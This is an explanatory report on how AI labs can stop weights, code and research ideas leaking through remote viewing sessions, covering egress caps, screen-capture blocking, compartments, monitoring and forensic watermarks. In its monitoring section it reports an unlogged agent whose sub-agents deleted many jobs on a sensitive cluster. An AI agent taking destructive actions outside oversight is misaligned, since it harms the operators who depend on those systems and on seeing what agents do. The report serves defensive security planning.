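A lab that lets people view its systems remotely can choose among six kinds of control. Keeping weight files out of reach and capping the data that sessions send help prevent the loss of a whole model, but they do almost nothing to stop a page of settings from leaking. The other four, which are blocking screenshots, controlling the room, showing each person less and watching for unusual viewing, reduce leaks of code and ideas, though none stops every leak. The controls are listed below in order of the largest possible loss they address, so a lab that worries mainly about ideas should start nearer the end.

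### Keeping weight files out of reach

If the account running a session can't read the weights, no program in that session can encode them on the screen. This restriction would have little effect on many researchers, because their work never requires opening the weights file. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included research tools that work "without direct access to model weights".

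Somebody still has to move, convert or repair the weight files. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and has a second person approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one account therefore can't reach the weights without getting past a second person. A lab could also forbid employees from using this permission from a remote desktop at home.

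Approval by a second person is weaker protection against a dishonest employee with a believable reason. Anthropic says its current security level does not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined in April 2026 as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone the approval system is meant for. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says Anthropic still excluded these insiders four months later, along with the most capable state attackers, whom it believes no frontier developer can yet stop. Most of a lab's researchers should therefore be unable even to request access to the weights.

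Separation can also fail through software that acts on the researcher's behalf. Suppose her account can't open the weights, but her training jobs can, and they write their results to a folder she can read. She then has indirect access to the weights. An AI agent with wider permissions than the person instructing it creates the same problem. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it occasionally gave its Mythos Preview model relatively sensitive internal access, which raised the risk of exposing sensitive data.

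To check the separation, an administrator can log in with an ordinary viewing account and try to read every copy of the weights, including backups, checkpoints, compressed versions and fine-tuning adapters. She should then try again through a submitted job and through any AI agent the account can use. Every attempt should fail and leave a record. Permissions change, so passing these tests once is little evidence that the account will still be blocked next month. Anthropic automatically runs some security tests whenever engineers change its infrastructure, such as confirming that two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. A lab could test its viewing accounts in the same way. It could also leave fake weight files where an intruder might look, as Anthropic planned to do in 2024. Nobody has an honest reason to open these files, so an attempt to do so would suggest an intrusion.

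### Capping the data that sessions send

Permissions can be wrong, so a lab also needs a limit on outbound data (egress) that still works when they fail. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had placed "preliminary" egress limits on the computing environments that hold its weights. It described these limits as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which are common elsewhere.

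The limits work because the weights are a very large file, which even an attacker who has taken over much of the company's network still has to move out. Under a low limit, the attacker must either take a long time or send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard for an attacker to finish before someone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which made it better at detecting attacks. It regards the limits as a step towards keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

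Anthropic has not said what its egress limits are, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In April 2026 it described the controls more modestly, saying they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The August report lists the limits among ten main security controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, without saying which, so the limits may have gaps that the public version omits.

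#### A worked example

A cap on remote-session data has to leave room for ordinary work. By Microsoft's figures, eight hours of continuously editing a Word document would send between 360 and 540 MB to the laptop, so a cap of 1,000 MB per person per day would allow it. Somebody browsing image-heavy websites at 6 Mbit/s would reach that cap in 22 minutes, so people who work with video or detailed charts would need a higher cap or a different workspace.

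At 1,000 MB a day, one person would need at least 2,000 days to send the 2 TB reference model and 125 days to send the 125 GB compressed copy. These minimums assume that every byte of the picture carries stolen data.

An intruder who controlled ten laptops could send the compressed copy in 12.5 days, so the lab also needs to cap the combined data rate of all sessions. The table gives the shortest possible transfer time at several combined rates.

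| Total sent per day | 2 TB | 125 GB | 12.5 GB (speculative copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MB | 11 years | 250 days | 25 days |
| 1,000 MB | 5.5 years | 125 days | 12.5 days |
| 5,000 MB | 400 days | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| 50,000 MB | 40 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |

Fifty researchers with 1,000 MB each could send 50,000 MB between them. To make stealing the compressed copy take a year, the lab would have to limit the total to about 340 MB a day, which is less than one person might use editing documents. A cap that allows a whole team to work remotely can't protect a compressed model for long on its own. It can only slow a theft enough for somebody to notice, so an alarm should go off well before the total reaches the cap.

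If the remote desktops are inside the environment that holds the weights, the session cap is the only limit between the file and the camera. Moving them outside adds a second limit, since a thief would have to get the weights out of that environment and onto a desktop before sending them through the picture under the session cap. The lab should measure traffic at its own end of the connection, because an intruder who controls the laptop could falsify a count made there.

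An administrator can test a cap without using anything sensitive by playing a long video in a test session and checking that the session stops at the right point and the security team receives an alert. She can then repeat the test from several accounts at once to check the cap on their total. She also needs to look for exemptions, because a backup service or file-sharing tool with no limit would make the cap on sessions pointless. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining work in 2025.

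#### Why a cap doesn't protect code

A traffic cap can't stop someone from photographing a page of code, because the lab already allows the session to send that page and the photograph adds no traffic. In the example, the whole 30,000-line training pipeline fills about 500 screens. At 500 kB per screen, a generous estimate, the session would send 250 MB to display it all, a quarter of the daily cap. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent the user from reading the code for work.

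### Blocking screenshots and recording

Microsoft offers two versions of screen capture protection. One blocks capture only on the laptop, and the other also blocks tools on the remote machine from capturing the screen, which matters if the remote machine can reach the internet or a shared folder.

Protection against screen capture depends on the device. Microsoft recommends Windows laptops for highly sensitive material because some macOS programs may not fully respect the block. Phones and tablets need a separate policy that blocks screen capture in the app, and they can't connect without it. Web browsers can't connect either. A refused connection is inconvenient but safe, whereas a Mac that connects and only partly enforces the block could give the lab false confidence.

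If a lab switches on only the laptop version of the block, users can still share the remote desktop in meetings through supported versions of Microsoft Teams. This is convenient for most companies, but it lets everyone in the meeting see the code, and the lab's block does not cover their screens. A lab should decide separately whether people may share sensitive windows in meetings.

The block on screen capture mainly protects against accidental sharing and spyware, according to c_rod, a contributor to Microsoft's forum discussion *Announcing general availability of Screen Capture Protection for Azure Virtual Desktop*. The contributor added that it can't completely prevent deliberate theft on a laptop the organisation doesn't manage, or with external equipment such as a camera or a box that records the video signal on its way to a monitor. Another contributor asked what happens if a user runs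 the remote desktop program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on her own laptop, since the real computer could presumably record everything.

The lab can close some of these gaps by owning the laptop. Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems containing weights, and it allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. These rules make it much harder for a researcher or an intruder to install recording software, but they don't stop anyone from recording the screen with a phone.

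Testing the setting takes a few minutes on each type of device. The tester has to sign out and start a new session, because the setting doesn't apply to an existing one. She then takes a screenshot on the laptop, shares her screen in a meeting and, if the stricter version is on, tries to capture the screen from inside the remote machine. Microsoft says the content should be blocked or hidden each time. She should repeat the test after major software updates and include at least one Mac if the lab allows them. She should also photograph the screen with a phone, if only to show managers that the software doesn't prevent it.

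### Controlling the room

To keep cameras out, a lab has to control the workplace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic insights. At the fourth, the company allows only devices it manages in some offices. People leave their own phones, laptops, wearables and memory sticks in secure storage outside, and the company enforces the rule with physical screening. Wearables include camera glasses, so a lab also has to plan for staff who rely on them to correct their vision, perhaps by requiring an ordinary pair at work.

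Exit checks can catch what the entrance checks missed. Guards might inspect bags and clothing or use walk-through detectors to look for drives, printouts and photographs. They can find a camera only if the person still has it, and they can't recover a photograph that a phone has already sent. Shielding the room against wireless signals, which also belongs to the fourth level, would help prevent phones from sending photographs. None of these measures would have stopped Ana Montes, who relied on memory.

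Onlookers are easier to deal with than insiders. From the third level, companies check whether anyone outside can see screens and whiteboards through the windows, and fit films, blinds or partitions. At the fourth level, they add privacy filters, which make a screen hard to read from the side, at desks near walkways and visitors. A filter doesn't stop the person sitting in front of the screen from reading it or recording it with a camera she is wearing.

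A lab can't search an employee's home, and few employees would accept a camera pointed at them all day. The fourth level therefore allows remote access to insights only from a small set of fixed offices, each approved once the company is satisfied with its building, connection and monitoring. A researcher could work from a branch office in another city but not from a hotel, a shared workspace or, on a plain reading, her home.

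A network rule can enforce part of this. Anthropic rejects operations on its most sensitive systems if the request comes from outside approved network locations, mainly so that stolen login details are useless on an attacker's own equipment. The same kind of rule could block viewing sessions from unapproved networks, but it couldn't detect who was in the room or what they were holding.

A lab can test a room by having a trusted colleague try to carry a phone, a pair of camera glasses and a marked sheet of paper through the checks. A few catches are weak evidence that the checks work. If guards catch all of ten attempts, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in four. Catching all of thirty would lower that limit to about one in ten.

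### Showing each person less

A lab that can't keep cameras out can limit what each insider is able to photograph. If ten teams each see only their own tenth of the training pipeline, an insider in one team can photograph 3,000 lines instead of 30,000. She would still work at the same speed, needing 50 pictures and about four minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this division, which they call compartmentalization, as the central principle for protecting insights. At their second level, managers share sensitive research only with the people who need it, but this is an informal habit. At the third, the company documents each compartment, lists who may enter it and has its login system enforce the list. At the fourth, the company encrypts the compartments separately, so someone who obtains the keys to one can't read another. Anthropic's 2024 plans similarly included role-specific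 permissions for training techniques and hyperparameters.

A lab can also hide individual values. An engineer who runs a training job may not need to know its learning rate. Her configuration file could contain a label such as "schedule 7", and the job would look up the real numbers when it started. In a related measure at RAND's third level, build systems combine sensitive components only when a job runs, then remove or restrict access to the result, so that fewer complete copies exist. A lab should always hide passwords and keys, because a program can use them without displaying them.

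A lab can hide only so much from its own researchers. The researcher tuning the learning rate has to see it, and much of AI research consists of noticing how one team's result affects another's work. The strictest rule bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single it out as particularly hard for AI researchers. A sensible compromise might be to tightly restrict tables of results and complete training recipes, which would be most useful to a rival, and leave routine code open to everyone who works on it.

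Information hidden in one place also tends to reappear in another. Training software commonly prints the learning rate in its logs. An internal coding assistant that can search the whole code base might reveal one team's work to another, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at frontier companies have already identified. To check for such leaks, a tester can choose a few hidden values and use an account that shouldn't have access to them to search logs, dashboards, chat channels and old presentations, and then ask the assistant for them.

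### Watching for unusual viewing

The people who still have access will include anyone the lab has wrongly trusted. Monitoring can reveal them by recording which files and pages each person opens, when and for how long. At RAND's third level, software models each user's normal activity and flags large departures from it, such as a sudden rise in the amount of data opened or a first visit to an unfamiliar compartment. TSMC's investigation reportedly began with logins whose lengths were suspiciously regular.

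It is hard to set an alert threshold that catches slow copying without raising many false alarms. Someone photographing the whole pipeline at one picture every five seconds opens 12 screens a minute. An alert at 200 screens an hour would go off after about 17 minutes, when she already had 40 per cent of the code. If she took 20 pictures a day instead, she would finish in 25 working days without triggering the alert, and her log would look like that of a colleague reading carefully. A lower threshold would flag more innocent people. In a company of 500, a rule that wrongly flags one per cent of staff each day produces five false alarms a day, and somebody has to look into each one.

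Why someone opens a file is often more informative than how many screens they view. A person who works on data filters has little reason to read the learning-rate schedule, and a person who has just resigned has little reason to open last year's experiments. To detect such cases, the monitoring system needs a record of who is working on what, which is easier to provide if the lab has already sorted its material into compartments.

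Good rules can fail when monitoring has gaps. The August report, as rud.is describes it, includes two failures in Anthropic's monitoring of AI use. In one, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent a task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. In the other, a setting turned off safety filters on outside contractors' work for eleven months. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so reviewers saw no flagged traffic. Neither case involved someone copying from a screen, but a viewing system's log could fail in the same ways.

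A lab should raise an alert when a log stops receiving new entries, and compare the list of people who can open sensitive material with the list of people whose viewing it records. It can also have a volunteer read far outside her usual work and time how long it takes someone to ask her why. Administrators should not be able to edit the logs. RAND's fourth security level includes writing important logs to storage that nobody can overwrite.

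That level also has the company combine building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages to look for employees who may be spying. This could expose a patient insider whose viewing looks normal. It would also put every honest employee under surveillance, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no estimate of how many spies it would catch.

### RAND's levels and the argument over cost

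The levels in RAND's 2026 report build on the levels RAND set for weights in 2024 but are separate from them, so a lab might aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists only the measures most relevant to screens.

| Level for insights | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures for screens | Remote work |
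|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Organised criminals, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Screenshot and clipboard controls, company devices only, formal compartments, behaviour monitoring | Allowed |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | No outside devices in secure areas, exit checks, two people present for the most sensitive insights | Approved fixed locations only |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated, physically hardened facilities; nobody works across the top compartments | None on algorithmic insights |

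The third level is meant to stop insiders and industrial spies, but the ban on outside devices, including phones, starts only at the fourth. The TSMC photographs were the work of insiders and a supplier's employee, the kind of people the third level is meant to stop, yet its screenshot controls would not have prevented them from taking photographs. Compartments might have reduced the loss, and monitoring might have ended the leak sooner. A lab at the third level that worries about photographs should adopt the fourth level's device ban, at least in the rooms where people view its most valuable material.

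Nothing prevents such borrowing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their lists a rough guide based on expert judgement and the existing literature, and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. They did not test how many leaks each level prevents.

The experts consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels and about the importance of compartments and insider threats, but they disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, signal shielding and similar measures were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew best.

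Measures that slow down research or change a company's culture were also highly controversial. The experts mostly agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense for a given organisation. The third level is within the range of what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whereas the fourth and fifth would change how a lab operates.

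If tighter rules take up 5 per cent of the working time of 100 researchers, the lab loses the equivalent of five people, or roughly $5 million a year at an assumed $1 million each. The leak in the earlier example was worth $25 million to a large rival. If the lab would lose as much as the rival gained, the rules would justify their cost only by lowering the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 20 percentage points. For a secret worth $500 million, one percentage point would be enough. The same rules can therefore be worthwhile for a few projects and wasteful for the rest of the company.

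### How courts run view-only access

Courts have long needed to let people read valuable code without letting them take it away. In a patent or trade-secret case, one company's lawyers and experts may have to study a direct competitor's software. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases that both sides can adapt.

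Under the model order, the owner puts the code on a secured computer that has no connection to the internet or to other computers. The computer is kept in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. Reviewers can search the code but may not copy any of it onto a recording device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit anything.

Printouts are a controlled exception to screen-only access. Reviewers may request limited portions of the code that they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports, depositions or trial, but not simply to read it more comfortably. They must keep the pages locked up, must not scan them, and must record everyone who has inspected the code. The owner can object to requests it considers excessive. Many negotiated orders also limit the number of pages, and that limit should depend on the size of the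 code. At 60 lines a page, a 500-page limit would allow the entire 30,000-line pipeline to be printed.

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in the same court agreed to similar terms in September 2024 for inspecting its training data. Their representatives had to visit OpenAI's San Francisco office and use a secured computer without internet access. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes but could not copy the training data into them. That rule is looser than the one in the Taiwanese trade-secret case, where the court allowed no notes. It also relies on somebody being able to tell a note from a copy, but a single learning rate written down by a reviewer is arguably both.

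These arrangements resemble RAND's fourth level, with a fixed location, no outside devices and someone watching. They show that people can do serious technical work under such rules. But reviewers come for a limited time to read existing code, while a researcher has to write code, run it and discuss it with colleagues every day. Reviewers also know that a judge can punish them for breaking the order. The closest match in a lab is occasional reading, such as an outside auditor's visit or an employee's look at another team's complete training recipe. A lab could keep a supervised room for that and let people do less sensitive work elsewhere.

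The lab would also have to back up visitors' work, because if they can't take copies away, the only copy is on the lab's machine. When the *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI in New York, the company gave their experts virtual machines on which to search its training data. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, and the lawyers said that without these the data was unreliable for tracing the newspapers' articles. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

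## Choosing and testing an on-screen watermark

A photograph of code doesn't normally show whose screen it came from. A watermark in the displayed image can identify the user, the session or the time. It doesn't slow copying, and retyping the content removes it, so it helps only when the copy is an image. The lab must also be able to read the mark from a bad photograph without identifying the wrong person.

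A visible mark is a name, a time or a code drawn across the screen, usually half-transparent. It needs little or no special software to read, but anyone who photographs the screen can also see it and crop it out or paint over it. A hidden mark is a set of small changes in brightness, colour, texture or the shapes of letters, which a program can detect later. It is harder to find and remove, but a camera can more easily destroy it by accident. A lab can use both, so that someone who crops out the visible mark may still leave the hidden one.

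### What commercial marks contain

Azure Virtual Desktop covers the screen with faint QR codes. According to Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop*, each code contains the ID of either the connection or the device. An administrator scans the code in a leaked picture and looks up the connection ID in the service's logs to find the user. The connection ID can't be matched to a user without the logs, so a lab has to keep them for as long as it might take to discover a leak.

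At the default spacing, the codes repeat every 3.2 code-widths across the screen and every 1.8 down, and cover about 17 per cent of it. A cropped picture is therefore certain to include a complete code only if it is at least 4.2 code-widths wide and 2.8 high. A lab can move the codes closer together, but this makes the screen somewhat harder to read.

Citrix, which makes competing remote desktop software, uses a text watermark. Citrix's *Session watermark policy settings* lists the user's name and the name of the remote machine as the default contents. Administrators can add network addresses, the connection time and a line of custom text, though Citrix advises against showing more than two items. The standard layout has one label in the centre and one in each corner, so a photograph of a few lines between the labels may not include one. A tiled layout, which repeats the text across the whole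 screen, is safer.

Omnissa Horizon was formerly called VMware Horizon. *How to Apply Watermark and Screen Capture Prevention in Horizon Client* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists a user name, network address and timestamp as typical watermark contents. According to VMware's documentation, which predates the new name, administrators can set the watermark's text, layout, rotation and opacity.

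These marks may not show when a photograph was taken, because Citrix shows when the session began and Microsoft's connection ID identifies a whole connection. If a researcher stays connected from nine to five, a photograph taken at four carries the same mark as one taken just after nine. The lab would need its viewing logs to work out when the photographed page was on her screen.

All three products also have gaps. Microsoft's mark does not appear when a user opens a single remote application instead of a full desktop, or connects to the machine without going through the service, and users can still do both. Citrix's *Working with the text-based Session Watermark feature* lists several video and browser features that prevent the mark from appearing, along with full-screen modes that use hardware video compression. According to Citrix, under one sign-on setting the mark shows "CitrixRcgUser"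 instead of the user's real name, which would make every leak appear to come from the same person. Horizon's mark does not appear in Windows remote assistance or in a second person's view of a shared session.

### How a hidden mark works

The designer first chooses the payload, the number of bits of identifying information that the mark carries. Fourteen bits can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 users. Recording the minute of the year takes another 20 bits, because a year has 525,600 minutes and 19 bits can count only 524,288. A mark that identifies both the user and the minute therefore needs 34 bits.

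Suppose user 5,731 has a page open at 14.07 on 3 March, which in a non-leap year is minute 88,687, counting from midnight on 1 January. The system writes both numbers in binary, one after the other, and should then encrypt them. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the mark and makes the whole pattern change every minute. Recording the time in five-minute steps would save three bits, if the lab can accept less precision.

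The next step is error correction. Without it, a single misread bit can point to the wrong person. For example, if the last bit of the unencrypted user number flips, 5,731 becomes 5,730. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, calculated from the payload, that let the decoder find and repair mistakes. One standard code, from the BCH family, turns 36 bits into 63 and repairs up to five wrong ones. This payload fits in the 36 bits with two to spare.

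If a camera gets 2 per cent of bits wrong at random, the chance of reading all 34 unprotected bits correctly is 0.98³⁴, or 50 per cent. The 63-bit code raises that chance to 99.8 per cent. At an error rate of 6 per cent, the code raises it from 12 to 82 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a patch of glare can spoil many neighbouring bits at once, so the system should scatter the bits across the screen and repeat them.

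The system then embeds the 63 bits in the picture, and on a live desktop it has to do this continually because the picture keeps changing. *ScreenMark* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by turning a 100-bit message into an irregular pattern laid over the whole screen at less than 2 per cent opacity. The pattern stays in place when a window moves or a page scrolls. Four earlier methods, which alter each picture separately, took between 15 and 25 milliseconds to mark a changed screen, but a display running at 60 frames a second needs a new picture every 17 milliseconds.

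When a photograph turns up, an investigator first corrects the perspective, using software that finds the four corners of the screen and stretches the image back into a rectangle. This returns each part of the pattern to its proper place. If the corners are missing from the picture, the software has to try many positions and sizes or look for a repeating part of the mark. A decoder then estimates whether each bit is 0 or 1, and the error-correcting code corrects as many wrong bits as it can. Finally, the investigator decrypts the payload and checks it against the lab's logs.

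### The mark in cinemas

Film studios have a similar problem with people who record films in cinemas. The specification from Digital Cinema Initiatives, a body set up by Hollywood studios, requires a forensic mark of at least 35 bits in both picture and sound. Sixteen bits identify a 15-minute period within the year. The other 19 identify the location, and can distinguish 524,288 locations, more than the number of cinema screens in the world. Version 1.4, from July 2020, still includes forensic marks, according to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*.

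A 34-bit payload is therefore a reasonable size for identifying a place and a time. But a cinema mark is much easier to recover than a mark in a leaked photograph of a screen, which is a single frame. All 35 bits of the cinema mark have to appear in each five-minute segment, which is 7,200 frames at 24 frames a second, and an investigator may use up to 30 minutes of the film. Cinemas also keep the kind of record a lab would need. Cinepedia describes a security log that the playback equipment creates and the film's owner can check.

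### What a camera does to the mark

Moiré does the most damage to marks hidden in colour or fine texture. It can change the colours of a whole picture, and its strength varies across a single photograph (*MoCHA-former*, 2025), so two crops from the same photograph may give different results.

Dark bands are another problem. Many screens dim themselves by switching their light on and off very quickly, while a phone exposes its sensor row by row, so some rows catch less light than others. *RIFLE* (2025) notes that in severe cases this produces a near-black bar that hides whatever was there, including any part of the mark. The camera also adds random noise and changes the overall brightness.

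Camera glasses lose more detail than a phone. In the earlier example, the screen filled about 1,130 by 725 pixels of the glasses' picture. A common display is 1,920 pixels wide, so the camera would record fewer than six pixels for every ten across the screen. Any mark that relied on single-pixel detail would be lost.

In a remote session, video compression removes detail from the picture before it reaches the camera, and may blur a watermark added by the remote machine. Adding the watermark on the laptop avoids this, but an intruder who controls the laptop might be able to switch the watermark off.

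Pages of text are the hardest place to hide a mark. A change of a few brightness levels is invisible in a photograph of a busy street but may show up as a stain on a blank page. White pixels are also at the maximum value of 255, so a system that brightens some pixels and darkens others can't brighten any on a white background, just as it can't darken any on a black one.

Liang and colleagues' overlay avoids that loss by blending the pattern with the screen, which gives values from 250 to 255 on white and from 0 to 5 on black. On a typical display, the range near white spans about 4 per cent of the screen's full brightness, while the range near black spans about 0.15 per cent. The mark's variation in brightness is therefore nearly thirty times smaller in a dark-mode editor, so a test on white pages is weak evidence of how well a camera will detect it on dark ones.

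### Marks that survive photography

In StegaStamp (2020), Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng trained one neural network to hide bits in a picture and another to read them after simulated damage such as tilt, blur, colour changes and JPEG compression. PIMoG (Fang and colleagues, 2022) concentrated on perspective, lighting and moiré, the damage most specific to screens. Many later systems keep StegaStamp's basic design.

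Simulated damage differs from the damage real cameras cause. *Sim-to-Real* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used unlabelled photographs of screens to train a network that makes the simulation more realistic. With the same embedding method, 2 per cent of bits were wrong in head-on photographs, compared with 6.2 per cent using PIMoG's simulation. The error rate rose with the angle, to 6 per cent at 40 degrees and nearly 16 per cent in the worst case at 70 degrees. At 16 per cent, the 63-bit code would recover the whole payload about one time in twenty.

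*Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reported better accuracy, with about 99.9 per cent of bits correct at every distance and angle in its main test. Part of the reason may be that its mark is stronger. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), measures how much a mark alters a picture, and a higher value means a smaller change. The paper's PSNR of 35.9 dB means a typical change of about four brightness levels out of 255, compared with about two for the 41.6 dB in *Sim-to-Real*.

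Both groups used small colour photographs of everyday scenes, with the camera on a tripod. Neither result shows how well the marks would work on a page of code.

In *FontGuard*, Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) marked text by changing the letters instead of the background. Their system replaces each character with one of several nearly identical versions, and the choice of version encodes the bits. They photographed marked pages on a screen, which makes this the most relevant of the recent tests. In the Chinese font SimSun, the decoder read 85.3 per cent of bits correctly at 12 points, 91.6 per cent at 16 and 98.9 per cent at 32, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

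An accuracy of 85.3 per cent can still be enough to recover a payload, because a page has enough characters to repeat it many times. At one bit per character, 1,000 characters can hold 29 copies of a 34-bit payload. If errors are independent, a majority vote on each bit would almost always recover all of it. A crop of 170 characters, about four lines of code, holds only five copies, and the chance of full recovery falls to about 42 per cent. The method also marks only text that the remote machine draws with the altered fonts, so it would miss charts and scanned pages. Latin letters have fewer strokes than Chinese characters, so they may give different results.

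*TRACE* (2026) moves the end of one stroke in each character, but its camera tests used printed paper, as is common in research on marking text. *CoreMark* (2025) lists scanned paper, photographed paper and screenshots as conditions a text mark should survive, but does not mention photographs of screens.

SteganoGAN and HiNet, two methods that mark the whole picture, got about 50 per cent of bits right when Wong and colleagues photographed marked text on a screen. The camera was the problem, since HiNet had read every bit from screenshots and neither system was built for cameras. Picture-based marks can still work on text. In *TRACE*'s tests, StegaStamp, which was built for cameras, got 98.1 per cent of bits right from photographs of printed documents. But its PSNR there was 27.2 dB, a typical change of about 11 brightness levels, which is hard to hide on white paper.

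| Work | What the test used | Camera conditions | Bits correct | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Everyday photographs, 64 bits | Screen at 30 cm, 0° and 40° | 98.0% and 94.0% | 41.6 dB |
| Chen and colleagues | Everyday photographs, 100 bits plus a screen number | Screen at 20–40 cm, and at 20–40° | About 99.9% | 35.9 dB |
| Wong and colleagues | Chinese text, 12 and 32 points | Screen | 85.3% and 98.9% | Not used |
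| *TRACE* | English text, 12 points, three fonts | Printed paper | 90.0–96.7% | 33.3 dB |

Liang and colleagues' overlay comes closest to what a remote desktop needs, since it covers any content and survives heavy cropping. It kept more than 94 per cent of its bits in screenshots cropped to 400 by 400 pixels, less than 8 per cent of an ordinary screen. But those tests used screenshots, not photographs. None of these systems has been tested on the full sequence a lab cares about, in which somebody photographs a code editor displayed through a remote session.

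Buyers should also check whether a method alters the picture. Methods that leave it unaltered can help prove who owns an image, but they can't show which employee leaked it, because everyone who opens the page sees the same picture. *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines features of an image with a message to make a separate key, which the owner stores. *TIACam* (2026) has the same limitation, although it recovered 98 per cent of a 100-bit message from photographs of screens.

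### The risk of naming the wrong person

A decoder always produces some string of bits, even from a photograph with no mark in it. The lab then has to decide whether the string is close enough to a real code to count as a match. Suppose 50 people each had the leaked page open for 200 minutes, which gives 10,000 valid combinations of user and minute. The chance that a random string matches one of them is approximately

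P = M × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where M is the number of valid codes, n is the length of each code in bits, k is the number of wrong bits that the lab will accept, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For n = 34 and k = 2, the bracket is 1 + 34 + 561 = 596. Multiplying by 10,000 and dividing by 2³⁴, about 17.2 billion, gives one chance in 2,900.

| Wrong bits accepted | Chance that a random string matches one of 10,000 codes |
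|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1 | 1 in 49,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 260 |
| 4 | 1 in 32 |
| 5 | About 1 in 5 |

The last figure is slightly too high because one string can match more than one code, but a test that gives a false match almost a fifth of the time is useless as evidence. Tolerating five wrong bits is safe only with a longer code. With the 63-bit code and the same 10,000 valid combinations, it gives a false match about once in 120 million tries.

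Checking against the logs is just as important. Without this check, a lab that accepted any of the 16,384 users at any minute of the year would treat about half of all possible 34-bit strings as valid, and a random string would usually match somebody after a try or two. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a false match. An investigator who tries 100 alignments of a cropped photograph, accepting two wrong bits each time, has about a 3 per cent chance of getting one.

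Someone could also forge a mark to incriminate a colleague. Chen and colleagues estimated the pattern of a shared mark by combining photographs from up to 100 screens, then added it to unmarked pictures. PIMoG's decoder read 99.3 per cent of the copied message from the fakes, and StegaStamp's read 75.6 per cent. Their own system's decoder read only 53 to 56 per cent, close to guessing, because its pattern differs from screen to screen. This might not stop someone who collects many pictures from one screen, which is another reason to encrypt the payload so that the pattern changes every minute. Even a perfect match identifies only an account and a time, and doesn't show who took the photograph.

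### An acceptance test

A lab should test a watermark on its own screens before relying on it. *PerceptFence* (2026) provides a useful test design, although it tests software that hides secrets from AI assistants during screen sharing, not watermarks. Its tests cover a terminal, a code editor, a log and a notebook, each in light and dark themes, at three text sizes, with and without compression. A lab can test its watermark under the same conditions and also capture the screen with cameras.

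| Condition | What to try |
|---|---|
| Content | Code editor, terminal, log, notebook, results table |
| Appearance | Light and dark themes; text 13, 16 and 20 pixels high |
| Session compression | A good connection and a poor one |
| Camera | Two phones and a pair of camera glasses |
| Position | 30 and 60 cm away; straight on, 30° and 60° |
| Crop | Whole screen, a quarter of it, ten lines of text |
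| File compression | Original photograph and a copy sent through a messaging app |
| AI editing | Moiré and band removal, sharpening, removal of visible text |

The first five rows come to 1,080 photographs, perhaps two days' work with a tripod. The tester can apply the crops, compression and editing to these same photographs.

The test should include AI editing because a leaker might use it without thinking about watermarks. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes both kinds of damage from photographs of screens. Such software may treat a faint hidden pattern as damage and remove it too. Cleaning can also help the investigator, as in *NiMark*, which repairs the photograph before decoding it. The tester should therefore run the decoder on both the original photograph and the cleaned one.

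The person decoding the photographs should not know which account produced each one, and should report how many led to the right account, a wrong account or no account. Average bit accuracy can hide these outcomes, because a system with 95 per cent of bits correct might make small errors in every picture or fail completely on every dark one. A reasonable target is to identify the right account in at least 95 per cent of full-screen photographs taken at up to 30 degrees, and never to identify a wrong one. If none of the 1,080 photographs leads to a wrong account, the true rate of wrong identifications could still be as high as about one in 360.

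The lab also needs to run the decoder on unmarked pictures. To support a claimed false-match rate of one in 2,900, it would need to test about 8,700 of them and find no matches. Software can produce most of these by cropping unmarked photographs in different ways, though multiple crops of one photograph are weaker evidence than the same number of separate photographs.

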